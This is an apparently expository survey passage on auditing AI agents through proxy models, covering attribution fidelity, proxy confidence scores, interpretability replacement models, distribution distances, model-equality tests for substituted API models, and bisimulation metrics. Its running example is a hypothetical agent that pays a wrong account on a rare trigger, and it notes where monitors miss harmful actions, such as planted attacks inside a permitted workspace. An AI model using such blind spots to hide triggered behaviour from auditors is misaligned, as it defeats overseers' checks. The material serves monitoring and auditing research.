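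Chlenski and colleagues called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for transferring findings about a model's internals in an earlier abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference. In the revised paper, they are more careful and attribute part of the pooled figure to agreement on the answers. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a proxy, because pairs that scored high on it also tended to score high on attribution (rank correlation 0.94).

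### Similar internals, different reasons

Attention patterns matched very well among the five models whose internals the researchers could read, with a median r² between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on how they combined the attention weights. But an open model's attention predicted almost none of the variation in a closed model's attributions (median r² of at most 0.004).

Attention fails partly because its weights cannot be negative, while a sentence can push the answer either way. Ignoring the direction of the effect raised the figure for average attention to 0.20 over all sentences and all target models, and it was 0.14 for sentences of the passage. Attention therefore carries some information about how much a sentence matters but almost none about which answer it favours.

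Agreement between models was also much higher on how far a deletion moves the internal state (0.843) than on how closely the direction of that movement aligns with the answer (0.201). Much of the first figure reflects the prompt's format, since deleting an instruction moves every model's state a lot but hardly changes the answer. For passage sentences alone, agreement on distance was 0.599.

Chlenski and colleagues found that signals requiring access to a model's internals were stable across models but were weak indicators of what drives the answers, while deletions made through an ordinary interface measure this directly. They call this pattern an access–validity inversion. Passage sentences were an exception, because the size of the internal movement in an open model predicted the size of another model's attributions (r² = 0.425).

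They also changed the instructions instead of deleting text. The task was to decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Across 400 prompts, ten alternative sets of instructions raised the models' average prediction fidelity from 0.385 to 0.480. However, the r² between the models' shifts under the new instructions was only 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had an r² of 0.840 on predictions but 0.095 on the shifts, so even two models from one developer may respond differently to a new instruction.

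### Where an open model can explain a closed one

An average over thousands of questions may hide a group on which the proxy works well. In a case study, Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B as a proxy for GPT-4o and ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's own answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, the same sentence was most influential for both models 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. For questions in the top third, a sentence picked at random would have matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time.

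An auditor can compute this ranking without querying the closed model. Qwen's confidence could not replace the ranking, because matching sentences were no more common on the questions where Qwen was most confident.

The proxy did worse in the cases that matter most for an audit. When a closed model and Qwen made the same mistake, the top third of sentences by influence overlapped by 66–80%, depending on the closed model. When the closed model was wrong but Qwen was right, the overlap was 40–49%.

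Chlenski and colleagues conclude that researchers should report both prediction and attribution fidelity whenever they use one model to explain another. Across their benchmarks, pooled prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons. In every benchmark, the model chose from a short list of answers. They did not test open-ended writing, where no single log-odds value summarizes the output. If an agent calls tools over many steps, a deletion may also change which states it meets later.

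Deletion also works poorly when an answer depends on missing evidence. A "false" answer on BoolQ often depends on something the passage doesn't mention, so no sentence can be credited for it. The same would apply to an agent that holds an invoice because the invoice lacks an order number. Deleting a sentence can also make the prompt unnatural, and models may respond to it differently than they would in actual use.

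### Finding errors without resembling the agent

A model that reasons differently from the agent can still be useful for spotting its mistakes. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, used an open model to check the actions of an agent whose own probabilities are hidden. The open model reads the agent's context, the description of the available tools and the proposed action. It then produces a score in one of several ways. The simplest is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the action is correct. Another, called teacher forcing, is the probability it gives to the exact values in the agent's tool call. A third corrects this for values that are common whatever the user wants:

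score = log P(action | full context) − log P(action | context without the request).

Zhao and colleagues judge the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct action scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for a score no better than chance to 1 for a perfect score. On 139 solutions to difficult programming problems, the yes-or-no score reached 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. The scorer in that test was a large open model from a different family than the agent. Most other tests, including those below, used Qwen3-32B as the scorer.

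| Task | Yes-or-no score | Teacher forcing | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, interactive coding | 0.894 | not defined | 0.788 |
| BFCL, basic tool calls | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.703 |
| NESTFUL, nested tool calls | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.620 |
| Tool calls with a required value withheld | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.528 |

The advantage over the agent's stated confidence is often small. Across five datasets with 2,439 items, the yes-or-no score was ahead by an average of 0.022. Another common check is to ask the agent the same thing several times and measure how often it repeats itself. The gain over this check was larger for some agents. Two sizes of one closed model repeated 94–96% of their calls exactly, which left little variation to measure. On these models, the repetition check reached an AUROC of 0.57–0.62, while the open model's likelihood scores reached 0.72–0.77.

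AUROC does not measure how often the agent errs, and even with a good AUROC, a reviewer may have to check many outputs to find a rare error. Suppose one of 10,000 payments is wrong and a score with an AUROC of 0.825 ranks them all. A reviewer who starts from the lowest score would check an average of about 1,750 correct payments before reaching the wrong one, compared with about 5,000 in random order.

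The scores were more helpful when the reviewer knew that a run contained an error. Zhao and colleagues inserted one faulty call into each run and let the reviewer check one call. On the xLAM dataset of tool calls, choosing that call by the proxy's score led to a repair 92% of the time, compared with 42% when choosing at random. On NESTFUL, the figures were 65% and 40%.

They also gave the agent the score along with each tool result. Success on command-line tasks rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, significantly more than when a random number replaced the score. On AppWorld it rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but a random number worked just as well, so that improvement is not evidence that the score was informative.

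A high score can even indicate an error. Teacher forcing favours familiar values, so it may rate a wrong but usual account number above a correct but unusual one. Zhao and colleagues found this reversal in some tasks and say that users need labelled examples to determine whether a high score indicates a right or a wrong action. They also restrict their claims to actions that a reader can judge from the context. A score computed from the text can't establish whether a supplier has really moved to a new bank, because that depends on facts outside the invoice.

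These results do not depend on the proxy resembling the agent, and a close resemblance could be a drawback. An exact copy of an agent that nearly always repeats itself would give a high probability to every call the agent makes, including the wrong ones. A different model may give some of those calls a low probability, which helps to locate an error but does not explain it.

### Simplified models in interpretability research

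Researchers often study the inside of a neural network by simplifying it and describing the simplified version. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such versions stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the models by keeping only the few most important dimensions of the representations that determine attention in the second layer.

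With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. The original was still almost perfect on new patterns, but the simplified model often differed from it. The simplified representation seems to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer ones that the original needs for new patterns.

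Another simplification produced the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model matched the original on every test except sequences nested more deeply than those in training. On those, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better, so an auditor who relied on the simplified model would have overestimated the original.

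In a larger test, four-layer models learned to predict the next character of Java programs. Simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement fell most when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. In those cases, simplifying one attention head, a component that moves information between positions, reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, so unfamiliar input does not always expose a difference. These were all small models, and each test simplified only part of one.

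### Replacement models for larger networks

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built proxies of this kind for much larger models at Anthropic. A transformer alternates attention with blocks called multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, made up of millions of units called features, to replace these blocks. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognizable concept, such as a city or the last digit of a number. The original network with the transcoder in place of these blocks is called the replacement model.

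A replacement model with 10 million features, built to stand in for an 18-layer research model, predicted the same most likely next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out words that the original predicted wrongly or with over 80% confidence, so easy words did not inflate the figure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still reports a match of about 50%.

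To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model, which copies the original model's attention pattern on that prompt and adds back the features' reconstruction error. This construction guarantees that the outputs match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work alike. The researchers use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the two models respond to perturbations of their internal parts.

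When internal activity was changed in the local model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones). The discrepancies compounded over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. For individual features, the influence that the local model predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the feature off in the original.

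One intervention tested how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The analysis suggested that the model computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as the explanation predicts. Adding 9 to itself would give a final 8, but the researchers warn against reading much into the exact number, because suppressing the 9 produced 91, and adding 6 to itself would give a final 2.

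Because the proxy copies the model's attention pattern, the analysis doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the analysis traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt. It did not explain how the model recognized 1945 as the right year, because that step depends on where the model attends.

### The same output by another route

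Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same ordered list. A substitute trained to reproduce a model's outputs may likewise compute them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network whose workings are known. The transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections, which reproduces the network's behaviour but misrepresents how the network produces it. Ameisen and colleagues had noted a similar risk in a prompt about capital cities, where a seven-step chain in one kind of substitute collapsed into first-layer features in the cross-layer kind.

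As a possible remedy, Olah suggests training the substitute to match the original's Jacobian as well as its outputs. The Jacobian lists how much each output would change after a tiny change in each input, so a substitute that matches it would respond to very small interventions as the original does. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how closely the Jacobians match for transcoders that each replace a single layer. On the open model Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that copy individual neurons of the original.

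They also built a replacement model from the original's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a small trained correction. It reproduced the blocks' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct therefore doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders from a different random start, most features also failed to reappear. In a transcoder with a million features, about 22,000 recurred. An explanation that relies on features that did not recur may be partly a product of one training run. The study's evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary, and it did not test responses to larger interventions, so it qualifies the Anthropic results but does not overturn them.

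Ameisen and colleagues treat their analyses of a replacement model as hypotheses and check them by perturbing the original model. A replacement model can therefore suggest the cause of a failure, but confirming it requires testing the original.

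## Distances between distributions of behaviour

An agent that chooses at random often acts differently from an exact copy of itself, so the auditor has to compare distributions instead of single actions. The auditor must choose which distributions to compare and how to measure the distance between them.

### Actions, occupancy and whole runs

The narrowest comparison is between the action probabilities in one state, π(· | s) and π̂(· | s). It leaves out how often that state occurs. The occupancy measure includes this:

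d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where t runs over 0, 1, 2, … and the factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. In the invoice example, the pair "trigger, wrong account" has an occupancy of 0.0001 under the agent and 0 under the proxy.

A policy's average return depends only on its occupancy measure, because

V^π = Σ d^π(s, a) R(s, a) / (1 − γ).

For the invoice agent, this gives −0.0001/0.01 = −0.01. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under any reward that is a function of state and action. Some lower bounds on the number of queries needed to find a rare difference also use occupancy.

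But the occupancy measure doesn't record which events happen in the same run. Suppose one agent tosses a coin each morning and holds either all of the day's 100 invoices or none, while another tosses a coin for every invoice. Both hold half of all invoices on average, and their occupancy measures are identical. Yet the first agent stops all payments on half of all days, while the second almost never does. An auditor worried about days without payments has to compare distributions over whole trajectories.

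### Total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Let P be the agent's distribution and Q the proxy's, over any of these objects. The total variation distance is

TV(P, Q) = max_E |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where E is any event. It ranges from 0 to 1. It is also the lowest disagreement rate that agent and proxy could reach if they shared one source of luck, so for policies that do not choose at random it equals the ordinary disagreement rate.

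Its guarantee is very general. If a quantity f always lies between 0 and B, then

|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ B · TV(P, Q).

The auditor doesn't have to know in advance which quantity will matter, as long as it is bounded.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)).

It is not symmetric. If the agent pays an invoice at once 51% of the time and otherwise holds it, while the proxy pays at once 99% of the time, the divergence is 1.57 from agent to proxy and 0.62 from proxy to agent. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a bound on total variation:

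TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q) / 2).

For a proxy that pays at once 49% of the time, the divergence is 0.0008 and the bound on total variation is 0.02, which equals the true value. A small total variation does not limit the divergence, which can be infinite even when the total variation is tiny.

### Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Total variation treats any two different outcomes as equally far apart. If the agent always pays on day 30 and the proxy always on day 31, their total variation is 1, the same as if the proxy paid a year late. The Wasserstein distance takes the size of the difference into account. The auditor chooses a ground metric c(x, y), here the number of days between two payments, and computes the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other:

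W(P, Q) = min E[c(X, Y)],

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing outcomes X from P with outcomes Y from Q. In this case W is one day.

If f changes by at most L per unit of c, its expectations under the two policies differ by at most L · W. With interest of €5 per day, the policies' expected costs differ by at most €5. This guarantee doesn't cover a fixed €500 penalty that applies from day 31, because that cost jumps. Account numbers are worse still, because two numbers that differ in one digit can belong to different people. The only sensible ground metric therefore gives every wrong account the distance 1, which makes the Wasserstein distance equal to the total variation.

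Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k(x, y), a score for how similar two outcomes are:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. It compares similarity within each group with similarity between them. A kernel corresponds to a list of features, and MMD is the distance between the two groups' average features. If f is a weighted sum of those features, its expectations differ by at most MMD times the length of the weight vector. MMD is easy to estimate from samples, but a poor choice of features can make it zero for distributions that differ.

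| Distance | 51% against 49% | 51% against 99% | One invoice in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.0001 |
| Kullback–Leibler, agent to proxy | 0.0008 | 1.57 | Infinite |
| Wasserstein, with distance 1 between different outcomes | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.0001 |
| MMD², with k = 1 for identical outcomes and 0 otherwise | 0.0008 | 0.46 | 0.00000002 |

### How the distances add up over a run

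Total variation over a whole trajectory is at most the sum of the per-step distances, averaged over the states the agent visits. For 100 invoices, this sum is 0.01. The exact distance is the probability that a trigger appears that day, 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00995.

The total variation bound is tighter for some quantities than for others. For the chance of at least one wrong payment in a day, it is 0.00995, which is exact. For the expected loss, it is 0.995 units, because a day's loss can be anything from 0 to 100 units. That is almost as loose as the quadratic bound. Occupancy measures give a better result for loss. The total variation between them is 0.0001, and dividing by 1 − γ gives exactly the discounted loss of 0.01. This works because the agent's payments do not influence later invoices. Where actions do affect later states, the distance between occupancy measures can be up to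 1/(1 − γ) times the average per-step distance, which is 100 times in this example.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a trajectory equals the sum of the expected per-step divergences, because the environment's probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel. This helps when there are many small differences. If one policy picks an option 51% of the time and the other 49%, over 100 independent choices, the per-step total variations add up to 2, which is useless as a bound because total variation cannot exceed 1. The divergences add up to 0.08, from which Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.2. The true total variation is about 0.16. For differences that are rare but complete, as in the invoice example, adding total variations works better.

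With Wasserstein distance, the auditor also needs to know how much the environment amplifies a difference. If each step can stretch a gap between two states by 10%, a small gap can grow about 117-fold in 50 steps. Bisimulation metrics account for this growth because they are defined using a Wasserstein distance between next states.

### Is an infinite divergence useful?

The divergence in the invoice example is infinite in both directions, because in a trigger state each model gives zero probability to the other's action. This makes it useful for testing whether the agent and the proxy are identical, since a single payment to the wrong account proves that they are not, however many correct payments came before it. A total variation of 0.0001, by contrast, could easily be rounded to zero.

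The infinite divergence is mostly a nuisance for a release decision. The divergence would still be infinite if triggers occurred once in a trillion invoices and cost a cent, so it cannot distinguish a harmless agent from a ruinous one. It also cannot be estimated sensibly from a log, because the estimate is zero until the first trigger appears and infinite afterwards.

The usual fix is to give the proxy a small probability of taking every action. If the proxy pays a wrong account one time in a million, the divergence per invoice is about 0.0014. If it does so one time in a trillion, the divergence is about 0.0028. The auditor's choice of probability therefore doubles the divergence even though the agent's behaviour is the same. Applied to the lower figure, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.026 on the total variation, which is actually about 0.0001. It seems better to report the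 total variation and, separately, any actions the agent was observed taking that the proxy could never take.

### Testing whether two models are the same

An auditor who sees only outputs can estimate a distance from samples and use a two-sample test to check whether it is larger than chance would produce. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, and the test's power is the probability of rejecting that hypothesis when it is false.

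*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used MMD to check whether companies selling access to Meta's open Llama models were serving the original weights. A company might save money by storing the weights with fewer bits (quantizing the model). The auditor sends 25 prompts, collects an average of ten completions per prompt, and does the same with a trusted copy. The auditor then randomly reshuffles the completions between the two sets to estimate how large an MMD chance alone would produce.

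Their best kernel counts the positions at which two completions have the same token (a word or part of a word). A kernel that recognizes only identical completions can in principle detect any difference, but a small sample may contain no identical completions. Counting positions can miss differences in how tokens are combined. For example, if one model writes AA or BB with equal probability and another writes AA, AB, BA and BB with equal probability, each letter is equally common at each position, so the MMD is zero even though the total variation is 0.5.

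The test could detect from a model's completions of Wikipedia text that the model had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on computer code. Its power exceeded 50% after only 42 training steps. It also found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints tested in the summer of 2024 differed from Meta's weights at both of the precisions that Gao and colleagues accepted as faithful. Some endpoints were further from the original than a completely different model would have been. Across pairs of providers and reference versions, however, the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their scores differed on a programming test.

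### Partial substitution and other designs

MMD is weak at detecting another model when that model supplies only some of the answers. If it supplies a share ρ, the average features move by ρ times the full difference, so MMD² is ρ² times what it would be if every answer were replaced. With a fifth of the answers replaced, that is only 4%. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that at this level the test detected an 8-bit version of a large Llama model hardly more often than its 5% false-alarm rate.

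Later tests use different evidence. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt once and compare the answer with 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model. They rank the answer among these by how highly the copy rates the words in each one. If the models are the same, all ranks are equally likely. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and compare the average log-probabilities of the first word of the reply. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask for a choice from a short list, such as a number or a colour, because models differ in which options they choose most often.

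*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. It measures how surprising each answer is under that model, subtracts the expected surprise, divides by the standard deviation, and counts the answers that score above 3. The number of these outliers grows in proportion to ρ rather than ρ².

| Test | Answers per audit | Detection |
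|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Median power of 77% against quantized or watermarked models |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | Power averaged over all substitution rates: 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit versions, 0.05–0.13 for 8-bit versions |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 10 single tokens from each version | AUROC of 0.915 over 290 altered models, against 0.670 for the MMD test |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four claimed models, with every answer replaced |
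| Mei and colleagues | 200 | Power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of answers replaced |

Each group tried to detect different changes, so the rows are not a ranking. The log-probability method is by far the most sensitive, and could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks with it would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models, returned log-probabilities. Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, but no provider confirmed any of the changes.

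### When honest copies differ

These tests also react to differences unrelated to substitution. Cai and colleagues compared outputs from several providers with a local copy of the same model, always taking the most likely next word, and never got an exact match in 100 queries. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists routing errors and the choice of graphics processor among the causes of changed outputs. In one of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, the MMD test rejected an endpoint every time because the endpoint's answers lacked a leading space. Restoring the space reduced the rejection rate to 21%.

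Mei and colleagues therefore test against a range of legitimate settings instead of one reference. Before counting outliers, they fit the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to the whole batch of answers. They set the alarm threshold high enough for every configuration in their range. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When they left out the settings that discourage repetition, it rose to 27% for one developer's own endpoint.

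Making a test tolerate honest variation reduces its power. Under the same wide calibration, adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests never detected a 10% substitution in 200 requests. Mei and colleagues' test also had trouble detecting the claimed model's previous release. For one deployment of that release, power never exceeded 7% on long answers, even with 400 requests or with a quarter of the answers replaced.

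### What a passed test allows an auditor to conclude

A test may find no difference between two models even when they are not close. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried the MMD test on endpoints whose real models they knew. The test wrongly flagged honest endpoints 4.7% of the time and missed substitutions 18.7% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also audited unofficial resellers of well-known models. One reseller's version of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the MMD test on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and a separate identification method also matched it to the right model. But on medical exam questions its accuracy was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The match on the first two sets of questions did not extend to the third, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

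A test's power cannot exceed its false-alarm rate plus the total variation between the distributions of the complete samples. For 3,000 invoices, that total variation is about 0.26, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can distinguish the invoice agent from its proxy at most about 31% of the time.

Equality is also the wrong hypothesis to test for many proxies. A decision tree distilled from a network differs from the network, so a large enough sample will lead to rejection whether or not the difference matters. To certify such a proxy, the auditor must show that an upper confidence limit on the distance is below the tolerance. A test of equality is more appropriate when the auditor wants to know whether the deployed model is still the one that passed an earlier assessment.

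### An agent's distance from itself

Agents that work over many steps vary much more from run to run than a model's reply to a single prompt. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, recorded the commands that coding agents ran, the files they opened and the hosts they contacted. For each of these three kinds of resource, they computed the share p(r) of each resource r in one run and its share q(r) in another, and defined similarity as

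Σ min(p(r), q(r)) / Σ max(p(r), q(r)).

They averaged this similarity over the three kinds. For a single kind, it equals (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance, so the distance can be calculated from the similarity.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60 over 77 tasks, which corresponds to a total variation of roughly 0.25. An agent's runs of the same task may thus differ by about a quarter of the full scale. When one or two of the three runs came from a very different task, the average similarity was 0.30, a total variation of roughly 0.54. In one task, an agent running on another model, GLM-5.3 Flash, had to find invented references in a bibliography. All three runs passed the nine tests, but one relied heavily on web searches that the others did not make. Its commands had a similarity of only 0.36 to those of each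 of the other two runs, a total variation of about 0.47.

Single runs of the agent have a similarity of 0.60 to one another, so a proxy whose runs are equally similar to the agent's is as close as a perfect copy would be. An auditor who demands 0.90 would reject even that copy. The auditor should therefore run the agent several times on each task before choosing a tolerance.

A proxy's runs can be very similar to the agent's and still lack their variety. Suppose the agent's runs have an average similarity of 0.60 to one another, and a proxy always repeats one typical run whose average similarity to them is 0.70. On this measure, the proxy scores higher than a perfect copy of the agent, which would score 0.60. MMD detects the missing variety because it also includes the similarity within each model's runs. With the similarity score as kernel, MMD² is 0.60 + 1 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.20 for this proxy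 and 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.60 = 0 for a perfect copy.

A harmful action can easily have too small an effect on the distribution to stand out from ordinary variation. The run with the web searches included 30 recorded file accesses. One more, to read a private key, would have changed their distribution by a total variation distance of only about 0.03. Bühler and colleagues check for forbidden actions separately, with rules under which a single system call raises an alert. In 50 runs with a coding agent, these rules caught 14 of the 18 planted attacks that the agent carried out and raised no false alarms. The four missed attacks all made changes inside the agent's permitted workspace, which no rule covered.

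## Bisimulation and bisimulation metrics

A distance between distributions weights an action by how often it occurs, regardless of how much it affects what happens later. Bisimulation instead compares two systems state by state. It treats two states as equivalent only if they look the same now and lead to equivalent states later.

### A matching game

Computer scientists first defined bisimulation for transition systems without probabilities, which consist of states and labelled moves between them. The definition amounts to a game on two such systems. On each turn, an attacker makes a move in either system, and a defender must answer with a move of the same label in the other. Play then continues from the new pair of states. The attacker wins if the defender cannot answer, and the defender wins if the attacker has no move left or play goes on forever. Two states are bisimilar if the defender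 can always win from them.

Bisimulation is stricter than comparing lists of possible runs. Suppose system A opens an invoice and can then either pay it or hold it. System B has two ways of opening an invoice. After one it can only pay, and after the other it can only hold. Both systems allow the same two runs, open–pay and open–hold, but the attacker still wins. The attacker opens the invoice in B in the way that allows only holding, and the defender responds by opening it in A. The attacker then switches to A and pays, which the defender can't match in B. The difference matters to a supervisor who wants to step in after the invoice is open, because only A still allows either outcome.

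We can express the same idea as a relation between states. The relation is a bisimulation if, whenever it relates s and t, every move from s to a state s′ has a matching move from t to a state related to s′, and the same holds with s and t swapped.

### Adding probabilities and rewards

Larsen and Skou extended the definition to random systems in 1991. In a labelled Markov chain, each state has a label, such as "right account", and the next state is random. A probabilistic bisimulation sorts the states into classes so that any two states in a class have the same label and the same probability of moving into each class. The two states may still differ in their probabilities of moving to particular members of a class.

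Givan, Dean and Greig adapted this to Markov decision processes in 2003. Two states s and t may share a class only if, for every action a and every class C,

R(s, a) = R(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a),

where P(C | s, a) is the total probability of moving from s into C. An algorithm can find the classes by starting with all states in one class and splitting it wherever two members differ, until no more splits are necessary.

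To compare two systems, an auditor combines them into one larger system, with no transitions between the states of one and the states of the other, and checks whether the two starting states are bisimilar. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) uses the same construction to define the distance between two decision processes.

The definition by Givan and colleagues compares what each action would do, not which action a policy chooses. When the agent and proxy act in the same environment, as they usually do, the two halves are therefore bisimilar whatever the policies. For an audit, the agent's policy has to be fixed in one half and the proxy's in the other, which turns each half into a Markov chain with rewards. Let r(s) be the average reward that the policy earns in state s, and p(s′ | s) the probability that s′ comes next.

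In the invoice example, the combined system has four states because the agent and the proxy each have an ordinary state and a trigger state. The agent's trigger state has a reward of −1, and the other three have a reward of 0. The proxy's two states are bisimilar because both have a reward of 0 and lead only to states that do too. The agent's ordinary state is not bisimilar to them because it has a 0.0001 chance of leading to a loss.

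The verdict would be the same no matter how rare triggers were. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) illustrates the problem with two states that each have some chance of moving to a third state, v. If v gives no reward, all the states are bisimilar. If v gives even a tiny reward, the two states are bisimilar only if their chances of reaching it are exactly equal. An auditor's probability estimates will almost never match exactly, so exact bisimilarity is of little use for comparing a real agent with a proxy.

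### From a relation to a distance

Desharnais and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answer with a distance in 1999, for labelled Markov systems, and Ferns and colleagues adapted it to decision processes. With both policies fixed, the distance satisfies

d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ · W_d(p(· | s), p(· | t)).

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second is the discounted Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, with d itself as the ground metric, so two next states are far apart only if their own rewards and futures differ.

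The definition is circular, but it can be solved by repetition. Start with d₀ = 0 for every pair of states and compute

dₙ₊₁(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ · W_dₙ(p(· | s), p(· | t)).

After one round, the distance is the difference in immediate reward. Each later round adds the differences one step further into the future. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a unique fixed point, where the distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar. With γ = 0.99, reducing the largest error to 1% of its initial size takes at most 459 rounds.

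Ferns and colleagues leave the policy open and take the worst case over actions:

d(s, t) = max_a [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ].

The two terms can also have different weights, usually 1 − γ for rewards and γ for next states, which keeps the distance between 0 and 1 when rewards lie in that range. The formulas here give rewards a weight of 1. At γ = 0.99, this makes every distance 100 times larger, so a tolerance from a paper using one scale will be wrong on the other.

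Ferns and colleagues also tried a metric that, when comparing next states, treats any two states that are not bisimilar as equally far apart. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. But when they used it to merge similar states of a small grid world with a high discount factor, a slight increase in the tolerance changed the result from no states merged to all states merged.

### Why the distance limits the difference in value

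The distance between two states is never smaller than the difference between their values:

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

The proof follows the rounds of the computation. Let Vₙ be the expected return over the first n steps, so V₀ = 0, and suppose that |Vₙ(u) − Vₙ(v)| ≤ dₙ(u, v) for every pair of states. This is true for n = 0. Let S′ and T′ be the states that follow s and t. A coupling is a joint distribution that links S′ and T′ while leaving each with its own probabilities. For any coupling,

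|Vₙ₊₁(s) − Vₙ₊₁(t)| ≤ |r(s) − r(t)| + γ E|Vₙ(S′) − Vₙ(T′)| ≤ |r(s) − r(t)| + γ E[dₙ(S′, T′)].

The inequality holds for every coupling, including the one that minimizes the last expectation. That minimum is the Wasserstein distance, so the right-hand side becomes dₙ₊₁(s, t). Repeating the argument for increasing n gives the result.

Ferns and colleagues proved the bound for optimal values, and Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, proved it for a fixed policy. If s is the agent's starting state and t is the proxy's, the bound limits how far the agent's expected return can be from the proxy's. Two states with equal values can still be far apart in the bisimulation metric, so value equivalence is a weaker requirement than a small bisimulation distance.

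### The distance for the invoice agent

Let x be the distance between the agent's ordinary state and either of the proxy's states. The agent's trigger state is 1 + x away from them, because the rewards differ by 1 now and the future is the same as from an ordinary invoice. The next invoice is ordinary with probability 0.9999 and a trigger with probability 0.0001, so the expected distance after one step is

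0.9999x + 0.0001(1 + x) = x + 0.0001.

All couplings give this result because the proxy's two states are interchangeable. Therefore

x = 0.99(x + 0.0001),

which gives x = 0.0099 for an ordinary invoice and 1.0099 for a trigger. The repeated computation approaches 0.0099 slowly. It gives 0 after one round, 0.000099 after two and about 0.0062 after 100. In this example the value bound is exact, since the agent's value is −0.0099 from an ordinary invoice and −1.0099 from a trigger, while the proxy's is always 0.

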